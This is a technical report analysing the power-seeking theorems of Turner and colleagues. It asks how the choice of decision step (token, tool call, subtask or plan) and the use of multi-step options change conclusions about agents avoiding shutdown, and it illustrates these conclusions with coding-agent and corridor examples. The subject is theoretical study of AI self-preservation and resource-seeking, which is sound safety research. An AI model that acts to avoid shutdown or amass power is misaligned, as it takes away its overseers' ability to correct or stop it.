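# How the length of a decision step affects conclusions about power-seeking in AI agents

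## Decision steps and the formal definition of power

In AI safety research, power-seeking means behaviour by which an AI agent gains or keeps the ability to achieve many different goals, for instance by collecting resources or preventing anyone from switching it off. The concern began with Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), who argued informally that almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that still exists and has resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalised the argument by proving that, in certain environments, keeping many outcomes within reach is optimal for most goals.

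Their mathematics describes an agent that makes one choice per time step, but it does not specify how long a step is. For a chess program, the natural step is one move. An agent built on a language model has no such obvious unit. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the tokens form commands, which carry out parts of a job, which together make up a plan. Any of these could count as the thing the agent chooses. In this report, a *decision step* is the stretch of behaviour that counts as one choice in a mathematical model. The question here is which conclusions about power-seeking depend on the length of that step.

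### One run at four step lengths

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. Its plan has five subtasks: reproduce the bug, find the cause, write the fix, test it, and document it. Each subtask takes 20 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test, and the agent writes 500 tokens per call, for a total of 100 calls and 50,000 tokens. These round figures are invented, and they exclude the text the tools return because the agent does not choose it.

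| Decision step | One action is | Choices in the run | Tokens per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the next token | 50,000 | 1 |
| Turn | one complete tool call | 100 | 500 |
| Subtask | one part of the job, such as finding the cause | 5 | 10,000 |
| Plan | the whole course of work | 1 | 50,000 |

All the rows describe the same run, divided into steps of different lengths. Researchers who train such agents already use more than one of these divisions. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, sorts current practice into two families. In one, a time step is a single token; in the other, it is a complete sequence such as a turn, meaning one full output after which the environment responds. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) divides a single episode into turns, segments within turns, and tokens within segments. The subtask row matches a much older tool in reinforcement learning, the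 *option*, an action that lasts many steps, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) fitted into the standard framework. *SeeUPO* points out that a job with only one turn becomes a "contextual bandit", a problem in which the agent sees the situation and chooses once. In the plan row, the whole plan is one step, so the coding run becomes a contextual bandit too.

The framework is designed to leave the choice of row open. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows time steps to be "arbitrary successive stages of decision making and acting", and its examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school. One exercise asks whether the actions in driving are muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, or choices of where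 to drive, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one level or the choice is free. This freedom matters much more when drawing conclusions about how agents in general behave than when building a controller, where a poor choice does little harm because it shows up as poor performance.

### States, actions and discounting

The framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still affects what happens next. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function assigns numbers to situations, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues assign reward to states, so the agent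 collects R(s) for each time step it spends in state s.

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. An agent with a higher γ is more far-sighted. Delay is counted in decision steps, not in seconds, tokens or working days.

In a *terminal state*, every action leads straight back to the same state, so the agent stays there forever and keeps collecting that state's reward. This is the usual way to represent shutdown.

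### Computing POWER

Turner and colleagues measure how much an agent can do from a given state using *visit distributions*. For a given starting state and policy, the visit distribution lists the agent's total visits to each state in the model, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t and, where chance is involved, by the probability of the visit. An agent in a terminal state has only one visit distribution, which assigns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) to that state and zero to all others. An agent with more choices has more visit distributions. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore records exactly what the agent can still bring about and when, which we can call its *available outcomes*.

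Multiply each state's discounted visits by its reward, add up, and the result is the value of the policy. Write V*(s, γ) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s. POWER is then the average of this best value over many reward functions, after two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it cannot control. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step. Without this factor, the quantity would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

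Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A terminal state with reward r has an optimal value of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present reward leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the definition's factor of (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the POWER of a terminal state is 1/2 at every discount rate.

In another case, the agent can either stay in its current state for good or move to one other state and stay there for good. From the next step onwards, it collects the larger of two random rewards. The chance that both rewards lie below x is x², so the average of the larger one is the integral of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. POWER is therefore 2/3, again at every discount rate. With n such outcomes, all one step away, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1).

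Turner and colleagues also work out a case in which the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state that it must leave on the next step. If the second state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. POWER in the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step to 7/12 for one that weighs all steps equally. POWER changes with the discount rate, even though the states and the transitions between them stay the same, because it depends on the timing of the steps.

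### What "most reward functions" means

Every number above depends on the uniform distribution of rewards. Somebody who expected the agent to receive high reward for being switched off would get a different ranking. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and permute it, reassigning its reward values to the states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" reward functions when, for every such family of permuted versions, at least as many versions strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it. Versions that tie count for neither side, and the claim still holds if the two counts are equal.

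*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a small environment from Turner and colleagues. The agent can go to a room on the left, go to a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two inner states. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 3, each inner state on the left 2, each inner state on the right 1, and everything else 0. The agent then shuts down. If the 3 is swapped with one of the 1s on the right, the best move is to go right for any γ above 1/3. The proofs rely on swaps like this. Suppose the same swap turns every reward function that makes the choice with fewer options strictly better into one that makes the choice with more options strictly better, and never turns two of them into the same function. Then at least as many reward functions favor the choice with more options as favor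 the one with fewer.

### The theorems

Two results hold at every discount rate. By Proposition 6.6, state s has at least as much POWER as state s′, for most reward functions, if the visit distributions available from s contain a copy of those available from s′. (Only the distributions from s′ that are uniquely best for some reward function at some γ need to be copied.) Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to a choice between two actions. If the visit distributions that follow the first action contain a copy of those that follow the second, then for most reward functions the first action leads to at least as much POWER, provided that after taking the second action the agent cannot return to the state where it made the choice. The first action is also at least as likely to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action.

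The larger set contains a "copy" of the smaller one only if some relabelling that swaps states in pairs maps every visit distribution in the smaller set onto one in the larger set, with discounted visits matching exactly. A branch that eventually leads to more places does not meet this condition unless the agent reaches the corresponding states on the same schedule.

Suppose the coding agent can either accept shutdown or enter a working state and, on the next step, settle permanently in finished version A or finished version B. Averaged per step, shutdown yields its own reward, while carrying on yields (1 − γ) times the reward of the working state plus γ times the better of A and B. Proposition 6.9 does not apply, even though carrying on offers two final outcomes and shutdown only one, because no relabelling turns "one state forever, starting now" into "one state briefly, then another forever".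 If the rewards 15, 14, 12, 8 and 0 are assigned to the five states (including the starting point) in all 120 possible orders, then at γ = 1/2 accepting shutdown is the best choice in 70 of them and carrying on in only 50.

Now suppose we add one action, "do nothing for a step", so that the agent can idle in the working state for any number of steps. The proposition now applies, because idling there forever is an exact copy of shutdown. The count at γ = 1/2 becomes 60 against 60, and a tie is the minimum that the definition of "most" permits. (These counts apply the published definitions to an invented case and do not come from Turner and colleagues.)

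Thorstad therefore slightly overstates the results when he derives from the every-γ theorem that most reward functions rank both rooms above shutdown. The agent cannot stay in the entrance of either room, so the copy is missing there too. A different pair of results covers shutdown.

Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 concern agents that maximise average reward per step, the limiting case γ = 1. For these agents, only the states or cycles in which they can remain forever matter. By Theorem 6.13, if one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then for most reward functions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal outcome, provided that the two sets share no states with the remaining outcomes that matter. It follows, by Corollary 6.14, that for most reward functions an average-reward agent does not end up in any given state that it could stay in, if it can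 reach others. In the coding fork without idling, carrying on is the best choice under average reward in 80 of the 120 orders, and shutdown is best in 40. At γ = 0.9 the split is already 76 to 44.

The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, so it does not rule out passing through an ordinary state, as a robot does when it pauses in the middle of a room. Shutdown is different because it is a terminal state, which an agent cannot leave. If most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, they make it optimal never to enter shutdown. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. If the game's dynamics stay the same but an arbitrary reward function replaces the score, then for most such functions an average-reward player avoids dying immediately, because survival leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open.

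It is less clear how far this extends below γ = 1. POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that strictly gains POWER at γ = 1 also gains it at discount rates close enough to 1. The paper gives no general threshold for how close the rate must be, and it leaves the corresponding claim about optimal actions to future work. The action that gains more POWER is also not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the alternative leads to POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

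### How much the theorems claim

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and trained agents are rarely optimal. They write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would amass resources at others' expense when γ is near 1. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the approach to agents that are not optimal and worlds that are not fully observed.

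A more basic objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by counting permutations. Thorstad considers a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values on paper does not show that the person might easily have become a robber, and listing more crimes they could have committed does not make that more likely. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some permutations are more likely than others. The objection seems right as a criticism of forecasts drawn from the theorems, but it does not refute the mathematics, which has a separate problem if the count changes with the modeller's choice of step.

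Thorstad shows that the count can depend on how the situation is modelled. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that the agent will tend to choose it over either room. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the states of Dreamland about equally, but that means no longer treating every permutation as equal, which the case against shutdown relied on.

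Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the theorems assume a fairly specific kind of goal, which is to maximise a discounted sum of rewards collected step by step. He instead uses finite decision trees in which only the final outcome has value. In such a tree, splitting one choice into two successive ones changes nothing, provided that the same probabilities over final outcomes remain available. The length of a step therefore matters largely because of how the MDP framework assigns value over time.

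### What a change of step can alter

Moving the coding run to a different row of the table can change four ingredients of the theorems. One is the *menu*, the set of actions available in each state of the model. The idling example showed that a single action can decide whether a theorem applies, and menus at different step lengths differ by far more than one action. If a model treats the whole plan as one step, it has no choice point at the 37th tool call, so it cannot represent an agent that changes course there.

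The length of a step also changes how heavily later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99 in both models, a reward at the end of the job keeps 37% of its value if the job takes 100 turns and 95% if it takes five subtasks. Step length also affects how much POWER can differ between states. By Proposition 5.5, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here. If the same two states are 20 reversible turns apart, applying the bound to each turn allows a difference of up to 0.20.

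Turner and colleagues let every state carry reward, so a shorter decision step also creates more *states that carry reward*. Rewards in training are usually sparser. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives a single reward when the run ends. At the token level, that reward falls on the last token, and every earlier token gets zero.

The length of a decision step also changes which reward functions are counted, as permuting that one reward shows. Along this run alone, a token-level model has 50,000 states after the starting prompt where the reward could land, and 49,900 of them are in the middle of an unfinished tool call. A turn-level model has 100, all at the end of a call. If the whole plan is one step, the only state after the start is the finished result, so a permutation can move the reward only to the results of other plans. "Most reward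 functions" therefore covers different reward functions in each model, and in the token-level model it refers overwhelmingly to those that reward the agent for reaching a half-written command.

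## Actions that last many steps, and what they do to the theorems

To compare two step lengths, we need a model that contains both, such as the options framework from reinforcement learning. It starts from an ordinary MDP, whose time steps we call *base steps* and whose actions we call *base actions*, and combines the base actions into longer ones. If the base step in the coding run is one tool call, finding the cause of the bug becomes a single action that lasts 20 base steps. We can then check whether the power-seeking theorems lead to the same conclusions for the long actions as for the short ones.

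### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three components. The *initiation set* lists the states in which the agent can start the option. The *internal policy* determines how the agent chooses base actions while the option runs. The *termination condition* gives the probability that the option stops in each state the agent arrives in. In their example, a robot has an option for opening a door. It can start the option only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. Similarly, a coding agent might have an option for finding the cause of a bug. It could start the option once it has reproduced the bug, choose each tool call based on earlier results, and stop when it has identified the faulty line.

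An option is therefore a closed-loop plan that specifies what to do in each possible situation. An open-loop plan, a fixed sequence of actions, also counts as a very simple option. Older planning research called such sequences macro-operators, and Precup, Sutton and Singh argue in *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options* that they are too rigid for environments that involve chance. A single base action is also an option, which always stops after one step. Running one option after another produces a further option, so the same definition covers a tool call, a subtask and a whole plan.

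Some useful options need memory. An option that times out after 30 tool calls requires a count of them, and the current state may not record how long the option has been running. Sutton, Precup and Singh therefore let an option's policy and termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but on nothing earlier. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of this field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), mentions that random termination can replace the counter. An option that stops with probability 1/30 at every step has the same expected duration and needs no memory.

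### Why the result is a semi-Markov decision process

An agent that chooses among options makes its decisions at irregular intervals. The standard model for this is the semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), an MDP whose actions may take different amounts of time. Sutton, Precup and Singh prove that for any MDP and any fixed set of options, an agent that picks an option, runs it to the end and then picks another is acting in an SMDP.

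The proof is short. An SMDP needs a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time it takes to get there. The states are those of the MDP, and the actions are the options. Once the agent starts option o in state s, everything that happens until o stops depends on the MDP's transition probabilities and o's own rules, not on what happened before the agent reached s. So s and o alone determine the distributions of the reward, the final state and the duration.

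The proof assumes that every option runs to its end, so it does not cover agents that can interrupt one. It also guarantees the Markov property only when the agent chooses an option. Halfway through an option, the current state may not be enough to predict the next base action. For example, the options for picking up an object and for putting it down can require different movements from the same position. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a slight loss of the Markov property, and one of its chapters avoids the problem by allowing only options whose behaviour is Markov in the original MDP. The loss could matter for the power-seeking theorems, because Turner and colleagues build their visit distributions from policies that always act the same way in the same state. An option can do things that no such policy can, such as going round a loop exactly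 twice and then leaving.

### Predicting the result of an option

To plan with an option, an agent needs to know how much reward it will collect along the way and where it will end up. If the option runs for k base steps and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards it brings, the reward model is

r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(k−1)R_k]

The duration k may be random, in which case the expectation averages over it. The other half of the model is the discounted state prediction:

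p(s′ | s, o) = sum over k of γ^k × P(o stops in s′ after k steps)

This number combines where the option ends with how long it takes, so it is generally smaller than the probability of ending there. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an option always ends in s′, half the time after two steps and half the time after four. The prediction for s′ is then (0.81 + 0.6561)/2, or about 0.733. An option that always took three steps would have the same average duration but a prediction of 0.729, so the prediction depends on the whole distribution of durations, not just the mean.

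Let O be the menu, the set of options from which the agent may choose. The best value it can achieve satisfies the Bellman equation

V*_O(s) = max over o in O of E[r + γ^k V*_O(s′)]

Here r is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, s′ is the state where it stops, and k is the number of base steps it took. If every option lasts one step, this is the ordinary equation for an MDP. If an option lasts 20 steps, the value of everything after it is multiplied by γ²⁰, even though the agent has made only one choice.

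These values convert easily into POWER. Sutton, Precup and Singh count rewards from the next step onwards, while Turner and colleagues also include the current state's reward. If an agent collects each state's reward on arrival, the optimal value in the options framework equals (V*(s, γ) − R(s))/γ in Turner and colleagues' notation. POWER is (1 − γ) times the average of that value over reward functions, so options can change POWER only by changing optimal values.

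### The four rooms

Sutton, Precup and Singh illustrate the framework with a grid divided into four rooms connected by single-cell hallways. The agent's four base actions are up, down, left and right. Each moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three directions. The agent also has eight options, two for each room, each of which takes it from anywhere in the room to one of the room's two hallways.

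They first placed the goal in a hallway and computed values by sweeping repeatedly over the grid. With base actions alone, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep. With the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps, because planning went room by room.

They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options lead only to hallways, so planning with them alone could never completely solve the task. At best, the agent would move between hallways and sometimes reach the goal by chance. When the agent had both the options and the base actions, planning came close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep. When the agent instead learned from experience, the hallway options again helped it reach the goal quickly at first, but an agent restricted to them did worse than the others in the long run.

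Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, found the same pattern for agents that maximise average reward. Their agent repeatedly travelled to a goal 16 steps away that was not in a hallway, so the best possible rate was 1/16 of a reward per step. The agent learned fastest with both options and base actions, while hallway options alone were of little use in the long run.

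The restriction matters for any measure of power. If the agent can choose only among hallway options, a ballroom and a cupboard with two doors each look alike, because both give it two choices. With base actions, the ballroom has many more cells where the agent could spend its time.

### When options change nothing

Neither the papers on options nor those on power-seeking connect the two theories, but their published definitions are enough to do so. Start with a base MDP and add any options to it, subject to three conditions:

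- **Menu:** the agent can still choose every base action wherever it could before.
- **Time:** a reward that is k base steps away loses k factors of γ, however many decisions the agent makes in between.
- **Rewards:** every base state keeps its own reward, including states that the agent passes through in the middle of an option, and the permutations behind "most reward functions" range over all of these states.

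Under these conditions, the best achievable value from every state is the same with or without the options. It cannot be lower with them, because the agent can ignore them and use base actions. It cannot be higher, because an option is only a way of choosing base actions, and V* is already the most that any way of choosing them can achieve. Precup and colleagues prove the key step, that an option's predicted reward plus its discounted state prediction applied to V* never exceeds V*(s). They call accurate models "non-overpromising". The bound holds because an agent that runs the option once and then acts optimally is following a policy, and no policy has a value above V*. So no reward function makes the option that circles a loop exactly twice better than the best ordinary policy.

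If V* stays the same for every reward function, then its average does too, so the POWER of every state is unchanged at every discount rate.

The theorems' conclusions also stay the same, because each reward function has the same permuted versions as before, with the same optimal values. The options don't change which base actions are optimal either. If starting an option is optimal, its first base action must be optimal too, because an agent that loses value on its first move cannot recover it later. So adding fifty options that all begin by refusing shutdown does not make refusing shutdown optimal for any more reward functions, which are what the theorems count.

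This is consistent with the idling example, where adding one action to the coding fork made Proposition 6.9 apply. Idling was a new ability, since no combination of the agent's existing actions could have kept it in the working state. An option only combines actions the agent could already take.

The argument relies on the agent being optimal. The wider class of decision rules that Turner and Tadepalli study includes some very crude ones, such as a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. Such a rule does not maximise anything, so a proof about maximum values does not apply to it. An agent that picked at random from its menu would also behave differently if fifty options were added. The invariance also does not extend to learning. In the four rooms, the extra options did not change the optimal values, but they did change how quickly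 the agent found them.

Modellers who move to longer steps seldom keep all three conditions, because they usually want to drop the short steps. If a subtask-level model of the coding run still let the agent choose every individual tool call, it would be the turn-level model with some shortcuts added.

### Leaving actions off the menu

Suppose an agent can enter state x or state y. From x it can move to any of three end states and stay there for good. From y it can move to either of two others. If every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the formula n/(n + 1) gives a POWER of 3/4 at x and 2/3 at y. If γ is close to 1, the better choice depends almost entirely on which end state has the highest reward. Each of the five is equally likely to have it, so x is the better choice for 3/5 of reward functions.

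If a single option that leads to one particular end state replaces the base actions at x, POWER at x falls to 1/2, while POWER at y stays at 2/3. Only three end states remain reachable, one of them through x, so x is the better choice for 1/3 of reward functions.

| End states the menu allows from x | POWER at x | POWER at y | Share of reward functions for which x is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
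| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Proposition 6.9 gives no sign that anything has gone wrong, because it applies at every discount rate on both the full and the restricted menu. On the full menu, it applies because swapping x with y, and y's end states with two of x's, turns everything the agent can do through y into something it can do through x. On the restricted menu, it applies in the opposite direction, even though the environment is the same.

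Turner and colleagues describe almost the same situation in an appendix, although they do not mention options. In their example, one state leads to two end states by easily found actions. Another leads to three, but two of those each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10), which an agent that has explored for any reasonable time will not have found. The state with three outcomes has more POWER under the ordinary definition, even though this agent can, in a clear sense, do more from the state with two. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best policy there is. Under this version, the state with two outcomes has more POWER.

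The right menu of actions depends on the question. The menu should include the base actions if we want to know what the environment allows, but if we want to know what a particular agent can do, it should contain what that agent can carry out, and a short menu may be accurate. It is a mistake to shorten the menu for convenience and then apply the result to an agent that can still use the missing actions. Klissarov and colleagues give an example of what a short menu can leave out: a ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a policy built from base actions could have supplied.

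With time and rewards held fixed, a shorter menu can never raise the POWER of any state, because it only removes policies from the comparison. It can still reverse the ranking of two states, as it did with x and y, by lowering the POWER of one more than the other. A menu can leave out some base actions without changing POWER, as long as at least one of the best courses of action remains possible for every reward function. At x, for example, three options, one for each end state, would have worked as well as the base actions.

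### Rewards along the way

An SMDP records only the states where options start and stop. The agent also passes through states in between, and the modeller has to decide whether and how to count their rewards.

One method is to add up the discounted rewards of every state the agent passes through in the option's reward model, which preserves the invariance result. But the total depends on both the state and the option, while Turner and colleagues' permutations move rewards between states. Applying the theorems therefore requires permuting the rewards in the base model first and adding them up afterwards.

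The other method drops the intermediate states and draws new rewards over those that remain. It is simpler and fits the theorems directly, but it removes every goal about how the agent does the work. Suppose a coding agent can test its fix in a sandbox or on a live system, and both routes end with the same passing tests. The new reward functions can distinguish the two routes only by how long they take. The turn-level model of the coding run has 100 places where a single reward could fall. Only five of them mark the end of a subtask, so the other 95 have no counterpart in the subtask-level model.

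Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how ignoring these rewards can favour the wrong option. Their agent starts in one of two rooms and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Between the start and the hallway is a field of cells that give a reward of −1 per step. One option takes the shortest path to the hallway, through the field. Another maximises reward along the way and goes around. Both end in the same cell, so a model that kept only the end points would either rate them equally or prefer the shortest path. The detour is optimal, with a value of 0.843 at γ = 0.99.

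Planning with the detour option was much faster than planning with base actions alone, and planning with the shortest-path option was slower than either. In every case planning eventually found the optimal policy, as the invariance result implies, because the base actions were still available and the models of both options included the rewards along the way.

A small example shows how the same choice affects a conclusion about shutdown. An agent can accept shutdown or do a job by one of two methods. Each method takes one step and leads to the same finished state, where the agent stays forever. Rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown yields its own reward per step on average, while the job yields (1 − γ) times the reward of the better method plus γ times the reward of the finished state. The chance that the shutdown reward falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number,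 so the share of reward functions for which the job is better equals the job's value averaged over reward functions, (1 − γ) × 2/3 + γ × 1/2. At γ = 1/2 this is 7/12, or about 58%.

We can turn each method into an option that runs from the start to the finished state in two base steps. If we add the method's reward to the option's reward, the job still beats shutdown for 7/12 of reward functions. If we instead drop the method states and draw rewards only for shutdown and the finished state, the agent earns no reward while it works. The job's value falls to γ times the reward of the finished state, so the job beats shutdown for only γ/2 of reward functions, which is 1/4 at γ = 1/2. Shutdown is now better than the job for most reward functions, even though the agent's abilities and the timing haven't changed.

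### Corridors of unequal length

Merging steps can also affect whether the theorems apply. Suppose a fork leads to two corridors. The left corridor has one intermediate state, a, and then leads to two end states. The right corridor has two intermediate states, b₁ and b₂, and then leads to three end states. The agent has no decisions to make inside the corridors.

Proposition 6.9 does not apply in either direction here, even though the right corridor leads to more outcomes. The proposition requires a copy that matches step for step, but an agent reaches an end state on its second step if it goes left and on its third if it goes right. No relabelling of states can remove this difference.

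The conclusion is false here, not just unproven. Suppose a reward function gives 1 in every state except one, where it gives 0. If the 0 is at a, the agent should go right. If it is at b₁ or b₂, the agent should go left. Neither corridor is better if the 0 is at the fork, or if it is at an end state, since the agent can choose a different end state. Left is therefore better in two versions and right in one, at every discount rate between 0 and 1. If the reward function instead gives 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, the result is reversed, with left better in three versions and right in five. So neither corridor is favoured for most reward functions in the sense that Turner and colleagues define.

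The discount rate γ also determines which action leads to more POWER. With uniform rewards, the POWER of a is 2/3 at every discount rate, while that of b₁ is 1/2 + γ/4, so turning right leads to more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

The modeller could instead merge the first two steps on the right into one option that takes the agent from the fork directly to b₂, count it as one time step, and leave b₁ out of the model. Each corridor then has one intermediate state. Swapping a with b₂, and the two end states on the left with two of those on the right, now produces an exact copy of the left side within the right. Proposition 6.9 therefore applies. For most reward functions, going right leads to at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal, at every discount rate. The merger removes no choices, because the agent had none to make at b₁.

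Finally, if we keep the merged step but discount it by its true duration of two base steps, the agent's visit to b₂ has a weight of γ², while the matching visit to a has a weight of γ. The copy therefore no longer exists, so the proposition fails again. Restoring the reward of b₁ as well would bring back the base model, where the proposition had already failed.

| Model of the right corridor | One state pays 0, the rest pay 1 | One state pays 1, the rest pay 0 | Proposition 6.9 |
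|---|---|---|---|
| Two base steps | left better in 2 versions, right in 1 | left in 3, right in 5 | does not apply |
| One merged step, discounted once | left in 1, right in 1 | left in 3, right in 4 | applies |
| One merged step, discounted by γ² | left in 7, right in 0 | left in 3, right in 4 | does not apply |

The 7 to 0 result occurs because the agent spends two base steps getting to b₂ but collects a reward for only one of them. Going right therefore looks like a waste of time even when every state on the way is good.

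One could build an agent that discounts a long option as a single step, so counting it that way is not necessarily an error. In *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) object that in the standard framework the base step determines how far ahead an agent can look, however long its options are. An option of 100 steps multiplies the value of everything after it by γ^100. They call the length of the base step "a somewhat arbitrary choice" and propose an additional discount that applies once per decision. In the extreme version, an option's duration has no effect on the value of what follows. An agent that discounts this way can choose an option that leads to a larger reward however distant it is, whereas an ordinary agent will choose a smaller, nearer reward if the difference in distance is great enough.

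Proposition 6.9 would not apply to the corridors even for that agent. Harutyunyan and colleagues still count the rewards that the agent collects while an option is running, so it would collect the reward of b₁ on its way to b₂, with no matching reward on the left. The symmetry appears only if the model leaves out both the extra time and b₁.

Turner and colleagues warn that Proposition 6.9 depends on "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries". Longer steps make those symmetries easier to satisfy because they hide differences in how long actions take and what happens during them. If a result for all discount rates comes from a model with long steps, it is worth checking whether the steps that the proof matches with each other take the same time.

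### What average reward protects

Theorem 6.13 applies to all three models of the corridors. For an agent that maximises average reward, only where it ends up matters, and in each model it can end up in either of two states by going left or any of three by going right. Swapping the two on the left with two on the right gives the copy that the theorem needs, and there are no other long-run outcomes to interfere. With independent uniform rewards, going right is better for 3/5 of reward functions, however many steps the corridor takes. Turner and colleagues expect the theorem to apply widely because many environments are regular in this way. For example, a robot that can settle in any of three similar rooms has three matching sets of long-run outcomes, even if the routes to the rooms differ.

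This protection covers only the states an agent passes through on the way to an end state. A short menu can still remove end states, as it did at x, and merging steps can still change the answer if the agent repeats those steps forever.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or commit to one of two maintenance routines. Each routine alternates between two states, such as checking a system and repairing it, and the agent can never leave the routine it chose. In the base model, a routine is worth the average of its two rewards. With uniform rewards, the better routine beats shutdown for 37/60 of reward functions, or about 62%. Theorem 6.13 does not apply, because no relabelling turns staying in one state forever into spending half the time in each of two states.

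If we merge each routine into a single repeating step and keep only one state's reward, the theorem does apply, and the share rises to 2/3. If we instead add both rewards together and still count the routine as one step, the share rises to 95%, because each pass then earns two rewards in one time step.

Wan and colleagues' definition of average reward for options prevents the second mistake by dividing the total reward by the number of base steps, not the number of decisions. Their proof that this rate is well defined assumes that it does not depend on where the agent starts, which is untrue of an agent that can lock itself into one routine or another. We don't need that assumption in this small example because we can calculate the rate for each routine directly. Dividing by two base steps per pass brings the share back to 37/60.

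## Discounting when steps differ in length

Dividing by base steps keeps average rewards comparable when decisions take different amounts of time. Discounting needs a similar correction, which the options framework already includes. If a decision step lasts k base steps, the value of everything after it is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor for one base step. Discounting compounds in the same way as interest. Savings that grow by 1% a month grow by about 12.7% in a year, because 1.01^12 is about 1.127.

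With this conversion, the agent makes the same trade-offs between sooner and later rewards whatever the step length. If the modeller instead keeps γ at 0.99, longer steps make the modelled agent more patient and shorter steps make it less patient.

### Converting a discount rate

A reward's half-life is the delay after which it is worth half as much. At γ = 0.99, this is ln(1/2)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. In the hypothetical coding run, with 500 tokens per call and 20 calls per subtask, 69 steps could range from a sentence or two, if each step is a token, to many times the length of the job, if each step is a subtask.

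| γ = 0.99 applies to each | Half-life in tokens | Weight of a reward one call away | Weight of a reward at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 69 | 0.0066 | less than 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| Tool call | about 34,500 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Subtask | about 690,000 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

If a tool call takes 500 tokens, an agent that discounts by 0.99 per token gives little weight to the result of its current call. Matching a discount factor of 0.99 per call would require a factor of 0.99^(1/500), or about 0.99998, per token. Developers who train language-model agents on long runs therefore can't apply a discount factor meant for turns to individual tokens.

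Engineers face the same problem when they change how often a controller acts. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish physical time from algorithmic time, which is the number of actions taken. By their rule of thumb, an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so if γ stays fixed while the steps shrink, the agent becomes "increasingly short-sighted". They therefore discount by γ^δt for a step of length δt, as does *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021).

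One way to avoid confusion is to state the discount rate per unit of time. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, use rates per second, such as 0.5. For a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds, this is about 0.98 per step, which is much less impatient than 0.5 sounds.

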